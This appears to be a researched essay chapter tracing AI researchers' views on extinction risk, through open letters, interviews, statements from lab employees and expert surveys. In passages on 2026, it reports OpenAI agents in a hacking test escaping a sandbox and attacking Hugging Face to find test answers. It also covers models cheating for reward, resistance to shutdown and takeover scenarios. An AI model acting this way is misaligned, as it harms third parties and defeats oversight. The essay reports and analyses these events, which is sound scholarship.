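They wanted computer scientists to investigate any possible loss of control, even if the risk was very small and far off. "More importantly", they wanted work on five nearer problems:

- bugs in AI software, including the difficulty of guaranteeing that a system which learned its behaviour will cope with situations it hasn't met
- cyberattacks, for example by people who tamper with the training data
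- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a system that carries out an instruction literally, like a self-driving car that does 125 mph because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible
- shared control, since a pilot who suddenly takes over from an autopilot may not know what is going on
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

The car has the same flaw as Russell's optimiser. Dietterich and Horvitz drew the connection themselves, saying that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. They disagreed with Russell more about emphasis and timing than about the mechanism. They thought the ordinary version of the problem deserved attention first, and they expected part of the solution to come from machines that stop and ask for guidance.

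The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had helped to set up at Stanford, published its first report in September 2016. Its panel looked at life in a typical North American city in 2030, focusing mostly on transport, health care, education and work. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, because nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own or was likely to soon. It also warned that public fear could slow AI research or drive it underground, which would hold back work on making AI safe. Because the finding covered only imminent threats, and the report looked only about fifteen years ahead, it left open whether AI could become a threat later.

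### A letter that both camps could sign

The Future of Life Institute brought the camps together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with money from Jaan Tallinn. Bostrom spoke there about research on making superintelligence safe. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says the organisers kept the press out and forbade anyone to repeat a participant's remarks without permission, so that researchers could discuss the subject without being named in articles illustrated with the Terminator. Most of the AI researchers present guessed that human-level AI would come before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*. They had chosen to attend a conference on the future of AI, so they probably took the possibility more seriously than their colleagues.

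The open letter that came out of the meeting called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". It said that AI might help to end disease and poverty, that the field should avoid the pitfalls, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It made no forecast and did not mention extinction. Tegmark, who circulated it, was looking for common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who thought the fear was hurting the field, and both groups signed it.

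An attached document listed research that people could start immediately, grouped under four headings. Verification concerns whether engineers built the system correctly, validity whether they built the correct system, security how to keep attackers out, and control whether people can still fix a system they got wrong. Superintelligence came up mostly at the end, in the section on control. A specialist in software testing could therefore find her own work on the list and sign the letter without having a view on Bostrom's arguments.

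CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and all three founders of DeepMind among the letter's first 70 or so signatories, along with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The total later passed 8,000, but anyone could add a name, so the list of senior researchers was better evidence of support in the field than the total.

Signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing that superintelligence is dangerous. Both founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up that Musk had invested in, were among the first 70 signatories. The same month, Popular Science asked the company what it was doing to guard against superintelligence, and concluded that the matter was "simply not on their radar". But the letter did improve the subject's reputation. A researcher who worked on AI safety could now point out that the president of her professional association had signed it, and she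 could apply for a grant from Musk's $10 million.

The institute held a second meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reports that LeCun, Etzioni, Bostrom, Hassabis and Musk attended. Participants voted on a long list of draft principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent supported. Most concerned matters such as privacy, transparency and responsibility for a system's behaviour, but the last few covered subjects that the 2015 letter had not. These called for avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, strict controls on systems able to improve themselves, and planning for catastrophic or existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact".

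Existential risk now appeared in a set of AI principles that most of the leading researchers present had approved. The text called for efforts commensurate with the expected impact, so sceptics who thought that impact was close to zero could still support it. Belfield (2020) notes in *Activism by the AI Community* that various groups followed with more than a dozen other sets of AI principles.

### Ninety-seven interviews

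The best evidence on ordinary researchers, about whom famous signatories tell us little, comes from the end of this period. In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates's *Interviews* reports that 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and that other people recommended the remaining five. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety, but Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of those invited from the conferences replied. Most interviewees were male, their median age was 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

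Gates first asked the researchers whether AI would ever be general enough to do the work of, say, a chief executive or a scientist. Three-quarters said at some point that it would, and about a third of those expected it within 50 years. Gates then described an AI chief executive and presented two arguments to them.

| Argument | Accepted it at some point | Never accepted it | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
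| Highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous | 55 | 40 | 2 |
| Highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and this is dangerous | 55 | 36 | 6 |

Nearly 60 per cent were counted as accepting each argument, but the scoring was generous. Anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it, even if they also called it invalid, as at least 18 people did with the first argument. Fewer people accepted both arguments. Among academics who gave a clear answer to each, 44 per cent did. Saying that AI is dangerous is also a much weaker claim than saying it is likely to kill everyone. One person, who knew the purpose of the study, classified most of the answers.

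Interviewees' objections to the first argument were mostly practical. They expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development, or to catch it in testing before release. Some thought that nobody would choose such a badly designed objective, or that a system could be safe without being perfectly aligned. Others said that humans are misaligned too, and society copes. In response to the second argument, interviewees said that designers would not create such an incentive, or that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen interviewees were more worried about people misusing AI.

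Opinions varied by speciality, though the groups were small. About two-thirds of the deep-learning researchers accepted the first argument, compared with fewer than half of those in computer vision. People who accepted the arguments also tended to have more influential publications than those who did not.

### Why the two groups kept apart

Eight years after *Superintelligence* was published, only 41 per cent of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment. Of those who hadn't, 30 accepted the first argument when Gates explained it. This fits Karnofsky's conclusion that many of the silent experts had never considered the question.

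The response depended partly on where the ideas came from. Machine-learning researchers find out about new work through a few conferences, and they trust peer-reviewed papers. Concern about superintelligence had developed on mailing lists and blogs, and MIRI published much of its research on its own website. Even in 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues) called AI safety a "nascent research community" with no independent conference, although the big conferences by then regularly held workshops on it. Research on fairness in machine learning was about as young but already had its own conference.

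Bostrom's style was also foreign to machine-learning researchers, because he reasoned by analogy and thought experiment about machines that did not exist. In machine learning, a claim normally comes with an experiment, and a researcher who doubts it can run the code. Some of Gates's interviewees said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems before working on it. That rule is sensible for most engineering but works less well for a danger that might appear only in very capable systems. Without the rule, though, a field would have trouble telling good warnings from bad ones.

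Both sides also had something to gain from their opinions. A researcher could ignore the question and lose nothing, but deciding that the work was dangerous would put a career and perhaps a very large salary in doubt. Safety organisations, meanwhile, raised money by persuading donors that the danger was real. Gates's project had support from a group that recruits people to AI safety, and the published analysis ends with advice on how to talk to sceptics. The arguments on either side may still be sound, but these incentives are a reason to give less weight to what people on each side believed.

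When Gates's team wrote to the interviewees five or six months later, 51 per cent said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 55 who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would first need more knowledge, better incentives or a more specific research question. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities had tried to supply such questions in 2016 with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

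## Which leading researchers changed their minds after 2022, and which did not?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within six months, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, were warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The third, Yann LeCun, did not share their worry.

### What moved Hinton and Bengio

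Hinton had known the argument about superintelligence for years. In 2015 he told Bostrom, in front of a reporter from The New Yorker, that such systems would not arrive before 2070. He expected the most dangerous kind of AI to come long after his death. He also predicted that governments would use AI to terrorise people, but said he carried on with his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

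In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google. *Taking control* (2023), a paper arguing for strict limits on AI, says he quit to warn about extinction. But Hinton said that he was 75 and wanted to retire, and that he also wanted to discuss the dangers without having to think about the effect on Google, which he said had behaved responsibly.

Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away, and that he no longer did. He revised his estimate because he had changed his mind about digital computers. For decades he had assumed that neural networks were poor imitations of the brain and would improve as they became more like it. By early 2023 he suspected that they already learned better than the brain does. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the largest language models at a trillion or fewer, yet GPT-4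 seemed to contain hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He inferred that the models' learning procedure might pack more knowledge into each connection.

His other reason came from work at Google on low-power analogue hardware. Analogue chips differ slightly, and what each one learns depends on its own quirks, so engineers can't copy what one chip has learned onto another. Brains have the same limitation, which is why a teacher has to pass on what she knows a few sentences at a time. But engineers can run a thousand identical copies of a digital model, let each copy read different data, and average the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what all of them learned.

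This argument is a reason to expect digital systems to have more knowledge than people, but it doesn't support the further claim that they would have goals. Hinton bases that claim on instrumental convergence, which Bostrom and others had described long before.

Bengio's account is also mostly about timing. He spent the weeks after ChatGPT's release looking for its weaknesses and became alarmed by how well it worked. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only a few years or decades. He has since said that he had heard the warnings earlier, partly from his own students, and paid them little attention. He wrote that researchers like to think well of their work, and that thinking about his young grandson made the subject harder to avoid.

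Both men say that the models changed their minds, and neither says the movement's writings did. But after changing their forecasts, they used arguments that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell had already worked out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough, and concentrates on loss of control because that could end in human extinction. Effective altruists had been reasoning this way for over a decade.

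Bengio now runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. The system resembles the tool that Karnofsky proposed in 2012. According to Wiblin (2026), critics of the plan think it may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are moving so fast. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in December 2024 Hinton gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In a talk that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises, he gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe within twenty years.

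### From research to slowing down

The open letter of 2015 had asked for research. After ChatGPT, researchers began to sign statements about stopping or slowing development.

| Date | Statement | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | At least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority |
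| October 2023 (in *Science*, May 2024) | Paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others | A third of AI research budgets for safety, and governments able to halt development |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | US support for developing ways to slow all the leading developers at once |
| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators inside the labs, and coordination on pace |
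| 28 September 2026 | Paper on an intelligence explosion | Government preparation for AI that automates AI research |

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter within two weeks of GPT-4's release. It drew more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Bengio, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. The total later passed 30,000. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Russell also supported the letter. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, signed too, although the same source lists Musk as the only leader of an AI company to do so. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of their companies paused.

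People refused to sign the letter for opposite reasons. LeCun disagreed with its premise, and he and Andrew Ng argued against a pause in an online discussion that April. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that the proposed pause was far too little. Hinton thought the Chinese would carry on if Americans stopped. Several AI ethics researchers objected that the letter neglected harms AI was already causing.

In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, released a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the problem to pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested the one-sentence format because he thought it would attract broader agreement than a letter. More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Hinton and Bengio. The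 movement's money had therefore helped to publicise Hinton's opinion, even if it had not produced it. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. The statement didn't call for any specific action, so they could agree with it and go on training models. LeCun and Ng did not sign.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) was much more specific. Its 25 authors included Russell, the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted developers of the most powerful systems to have to show that their plans were safe, as aircraft makers do, and they wanted governments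 to be able to license such systems or stop work on them. Some of the rules would take effect automatically when AI reached a given level of ability and relax if progress slowed, so people could support the same law whether or not they expected superintelligence soon.

The Future of Life Institute's next statement, in October 2025, went furthest, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It had over 50,000 signatories at an early count, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, as did public figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but the heads of the leading labs did not. Unlike the pause letter, the statement set no date for work to resume. It required "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely, and researchers had been arguing about that since 2014, so a ban could last a very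 long time.

### The people inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the AI companies published Pacing the Frontier. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access, and then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers.

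The employees wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) suggested that the careful wording reflected the regulatory climate, since the government had recently forced both Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict new models.

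akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserves the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison later found 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. So did Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who had estimated the risk in six steps for Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Some signatories were recruiters or salespeople, so the list is not a count of researchers.

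The signatories are also a small share of the staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a calculation based on LinkedIn employee numbers that puts their share at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

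The signatories agreed on little beyond the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was too soft, and that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to machines that replace humanity. He was right about the ambiguity, which also allowed so many people to sign. The request was much milder than the call for a ban less than a year earlier, but insiders had signed it, so their employers could not dismiss it as the work of outsiders.

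Amodei had worried about catastrophe all along, but during the year he changed his mind about what people should do about it. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. On 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs. According to ANI, he also used the essay to call on companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and on governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for other labs. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that Amodei set out what he thought AI legislation should contain in a second essay.

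Sixteen days after the first essay, Hinton and Bengio published a paper with some 20 other researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. All wrote in a personal capacity. They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, an intelligence explosion could compress years of progress into months. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) lists their evidence, including Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI did with only light supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The researchers tentatively suggested that AI might carry out months-long research projects on its own by mid-2028. They wanted governments to prepare before any intelligence explosion began, because it might be too late afterwards.

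Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote the new paper. In 2015 he and Tom Dietterich had told the public why an intelligence explosion was unlikely. He had never ruled one out, and the paper said only that one could happen, but he was now telling governments to prepare for it. He was never a convert to effective altruism.

### LeCun, Ng and Marcus

LeCun gave the fullest account of his dissent three days after that paper came out. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity or about the recent incidents with rogue agents. He said OpenAI's agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes (closed test environments) meant to confine them were "leaky and horribly designed". In his view, many labs don't understand cybersecurity, and better engineering would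 have prevented the incidents.

LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But the defence that the agents were only doing what someone had asked is not very reassuring, because Dietterich and Horvitz's "Sorcerer's Apprentice" and Russell's travel planner also cause harm by doing exactly what someone asked. LeCun and his opponents agree on roughly what happened at Hugging Face, but disagree about whether engineers can keep containing the systems as they get better at finding security holes. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes that LeCun and the US Treasury secretary both blame OpenAI's management, yet LeCun concludes that there is nothing to fear, while the secretary concludes that companies must answer for the damage.

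LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic" and a "complete disaster", and said that "paranoia" leads its adherents in the labs to make bad decisions. He called Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and cited Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky as evidence that Dario belongs to the movement. The two are married, but this is evidence about how Dario formed his opinions, not about whether they are true.

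According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun fears regulatory capture more than extinction. In regulatory capture, the dominant companies shape the rules so that smaller ones can't compete, which can happen even if everyone involved is sincere. Perfil reports that LeCun called Amodei honest, and LeCun told Forlini that warning people AI could kill them was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He therefore doesn't seem to think the warnings are a sales pitch, though some people who quote him do.

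LeCun's opinion has been stable since 2014. He still thinks that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, which he regards as a product of human evolution. He also thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they get. After twelve years at Meta he founded AMI Labs, which is building "world models" that learn how the physical world behaves. He now has a commercial interest in being right about language models, but he held that view before he founded the company.

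Andrew Ng didn't change his mind either, though he discussed catastrophic risk with Hinton on video in June 2023. The two agreed that AI scientists should seek a consensus, as climate scientists had. That October, Ng told an Australian newspaper that large technology companies were promoting fear of extinction to bring about regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. Hinton replied publicly that he had left Google to speak freely, which counted against Ng's explanation. Ng went on to oppose California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from large models, arguing that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the underlying technology. By then he was mainly concerned about the effects of regulation, and less about whether the problem was tractable.

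Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, doesn't fit into either group. Like LeCun, he has argued for years that making language models larger will not produce general intelligence. Yet he signed the pause letter, and in May 2023 he testified alongside Altman before the US Senate and called for a new agency to oversee AI. He was worried about the wide use of unreliable systems and the power of the companies that sell them. Support for a slowdown is therefore a poor measure of how many people expect superintelligence, because researchers who think today's models are overrated may also support one.

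### Christiano in Toronto

Paul Christiano was never a sceptic. He had advised Open Philanthropy and helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, and in February 2023 he gave a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). But he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In September 2026 he said he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

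That November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he was introduced by Hinton, who co-founded the series. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) records his view that the odds would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped for much better odds because he didn't expect development to go at full speed. He also stressed that he had no model behind these figures and that any number was somebody's subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió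 de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. The coin-flip estimate is consistent with these figures because it applies only to the fastest possible development.

Christiano interpreted the Hugging Face attack very differently from LeCun. He argued that training rewards models for high scores, that they increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He said the attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

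He also pointed to how quickly AI was improving. A year earlier, AI systems could do less than 2 per cent of a set of roughly ten-hour freelance jobs acceptably, and he said the figure was now around 40 per cent. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if AI sped up machine-learning research in the same way, though he acknowledged that the field is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments.

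### Why some moved and others did not

Commercial interest explains little about why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. Hinton had left his employer, and Bengio was a professor. Bengio's LawZero has since received money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, but that was two years after he changed his mind. Commercial interest more plausibly influences the companies, because a coordinated slowdown could protect whoever is ahead. But employees who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI could lose a lot of money if governments slowed the industry, and several hundred of them signed anyway. Gizmodo, as relayed by Infobae, pointed out that safety groups have an incentive too, because urgency helps them raise money.

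Social pressure probably matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, it said that experts still found it hard to speak up about extreme risks. An Anthropic employee who signed Pacing the Frontier was agreeing with the chief executive. That 267 people withheld their names suggests that not everyone felt comfortable, but a signature from inside a company where the worry is normal is weaker evidence than a change of mind by someone whose colleagues mostly disagreed. LeCun makes an extreme version of this point when he talks of paranoia. Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that staff at several labs had sought counselling over fears about their work, but that distress could as easily be a result of believing the warnings as a cause.

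Persuasion also played some part. People in and around the movement had spent years working out the arguments, and by 2026 Hinton was relying on one of those people, Christiano. Their views on near-term timing are therefore not independent. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes Hinton as saying that Christiano's talks suggest it could happen within 18 months, that this is terrifying, and that he would say so to a group of government leaders that Friday.

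New evidence still best explains why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023. Both had known the arguments for years without acting on them, then acted within months of using much better models. People's memories of why they changed their minds are unreliable, but the order of events supports Hinton's and Bengio's accounts. LeCun had the same evidence but drew a different conclusion because, unlike Hinton, he did not believe that fluent language showed much understanding.

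In 2023 anyone could open ChatGPT and judge it for themselves, but much of the evidence that alarmed Christiano in 2026 is inside AI companies. He said that three researchers from METR, the evaluation group, had spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

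## What do surveys show AI researchers believe about extinction risk?

Gates's interviews in 2022 recorded whether researchers accepted an argument, which is different from how likely they think a catastrophe is. Estimates of that likelihood come from large surveys. In the largest series, the typical respondent for years put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, and in the latest round at 10 per cent. Most of the researchers invited did not answer, and small changes in wording change the results, so these figures should be interpreted cautiously.

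### The first polls

Müller and Bostrom ran the earliest survey to get much attention. In 2012 and 2013 they gave a questionnaire to four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 (31 per cent) replied. They first published the results in short form in 2014, then in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

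In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and expected superintelligence within 30 years after that. The survey also asked people to assume that such machines would exist and to divide 100 per cent between five possible outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18 per cent to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". People from the conferences on general intelligence gave it 24 per cent, three times the 8 per cent given by the 29 most-cited authors who replied.

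Oren Etzioni thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 he wrote to the 193 fellows of the AAAI, which reserves the title for distinguished researchers. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would be achieved. Eighty (41 per cent) replied. None of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. That September, in an MIT Technology Review article headed "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5 per cent placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

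Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine in November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and used the answers to draw a conclusion about its danger. Someone can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still be very worried about it. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, so his answer was counted as evidence that experts weren't worried, although he was one of the best-known researchers who were. Müller and Bostrom did ask about outcomes, and more than half of their respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad one at 15 per cent or more.

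Etzioni's complaint about Bostrom's sample was fair, and the researchers he surveyed himself were more distinguished and more likely to reply. His headline didn't follow from the question he asked, but his survey did show that in 2016 hardly any senior researchers expected superintelligence soon.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Most of the numbers that people quote come from AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at the leading conferences. In 2016 and 2022 this meant NeurIPS and ICML, and from 2023 it meant five conferences and a journal. The questions have stayed almost identical, which makes the series unusually good for comparing years. (Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that it reworded many of the questions.)

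AI Impacts has asked about catastrophe in two ways. Since 2016 it has asked respondents to divide 100 per cent between five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 it added a direct question, now the main one, about how likely respondents think it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Some respondents instead get a version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same result, and since 2023 others have been asked only about the next 100 years.

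| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median on the main extinction question | Even odds of machines that beat humans at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | not asked (5% for "extremely bad") | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and excluded responses from people it had invited by mistake. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the extinction question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

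*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 survey, reports that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from AI more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

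### A median of 5 and a mean of 15

The average answer to the main question in 2023 was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. Both figures are correct. Suppose eleven researchers answer the question, and their answers, in per cent and in order, are:

0, 0, 1, 1, 3, **5**, 10, 15, 20, 30, 80

The median is the middle answer, 5. The answers add up to 165, so the mean is 15. The two most worried people contribute 110 of those 165 points. If the most worried person said 30 instead of 80, the mean would fall to about 10 and the median would still be 5. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but only the mean reflects how worried the worried people are.

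In this group, five of the eleven people gave at least 10 per cent. Suppose the person in the middle says 10 instead of 5. The median doubles and six people now give at least 10 per cent, but the mean rises only from 15 to 15.5. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few people change their answers.

Something like this probably happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median on the main question doubled but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The claim that researchers' estimate of the risk has doubled is defensible as a description of the medians, but it overstates how much opinion changed.

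Two claims circulated together in 2023, that half of AI researchers give a 10 per cent chance of extinction and that the median is 5 per cent. They can't both be true of one set of answers, because if more than half of a group gave at least 10 per cent, its median would be at least 10. The figures came from different questions in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. The main question produced a median of 5 per cent, and the version about failing to control AI produced a median of 10. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors used the higher figure in a New York Times essay in March 2023, describing it as the opinion of half of more than 700 researchers. Only 162 of the 738 respondents had seen that version of the question. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so those 162 should resemble the rest, but their result is less precise than one from all 738 would be.

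News reports and advocates often misrepresent the figures. IFLScience called the 5 per cent median of 2023 a mean. Gizmodo wrote that the survey "says there's a 5% chance" that AI wipes out humanity, as if the researchers had jointly measured the risk. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question he was citing also covers permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some of their written comments suggest the share is low.

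### What other pollsters asked

In May and June 2022, a group of language-processing researchers surveyed their field. They received answers from 327 people who had published at least twice in its main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of those who qualified. Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" doesn't correspond to a specific probability, so the result can't be read as an estimate of the risk. It does show that a large minority of the language-processing researchers who responded took the possibility of catastrophe seriously months before ChatGPT came out.

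The AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for its March 2025 report. The survey didn't ask for a probability of extinction. More than three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. This was the most quoted finding, and AFP covered it in The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents who held this view could still expect AGI soon by some other method, though many commentators took the finding as a rebuff to the companies' forecasts. More than 70 per cent also opposed halting AGI research until people know how to fully control the resulting systems.

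Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, tested their familiarity with AI safety. It found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, a central premise of the case for worrying about superintelligence. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would help, but the correlation could also arise if people who find the worry unconvincing don't bother to learn its vocabulary.

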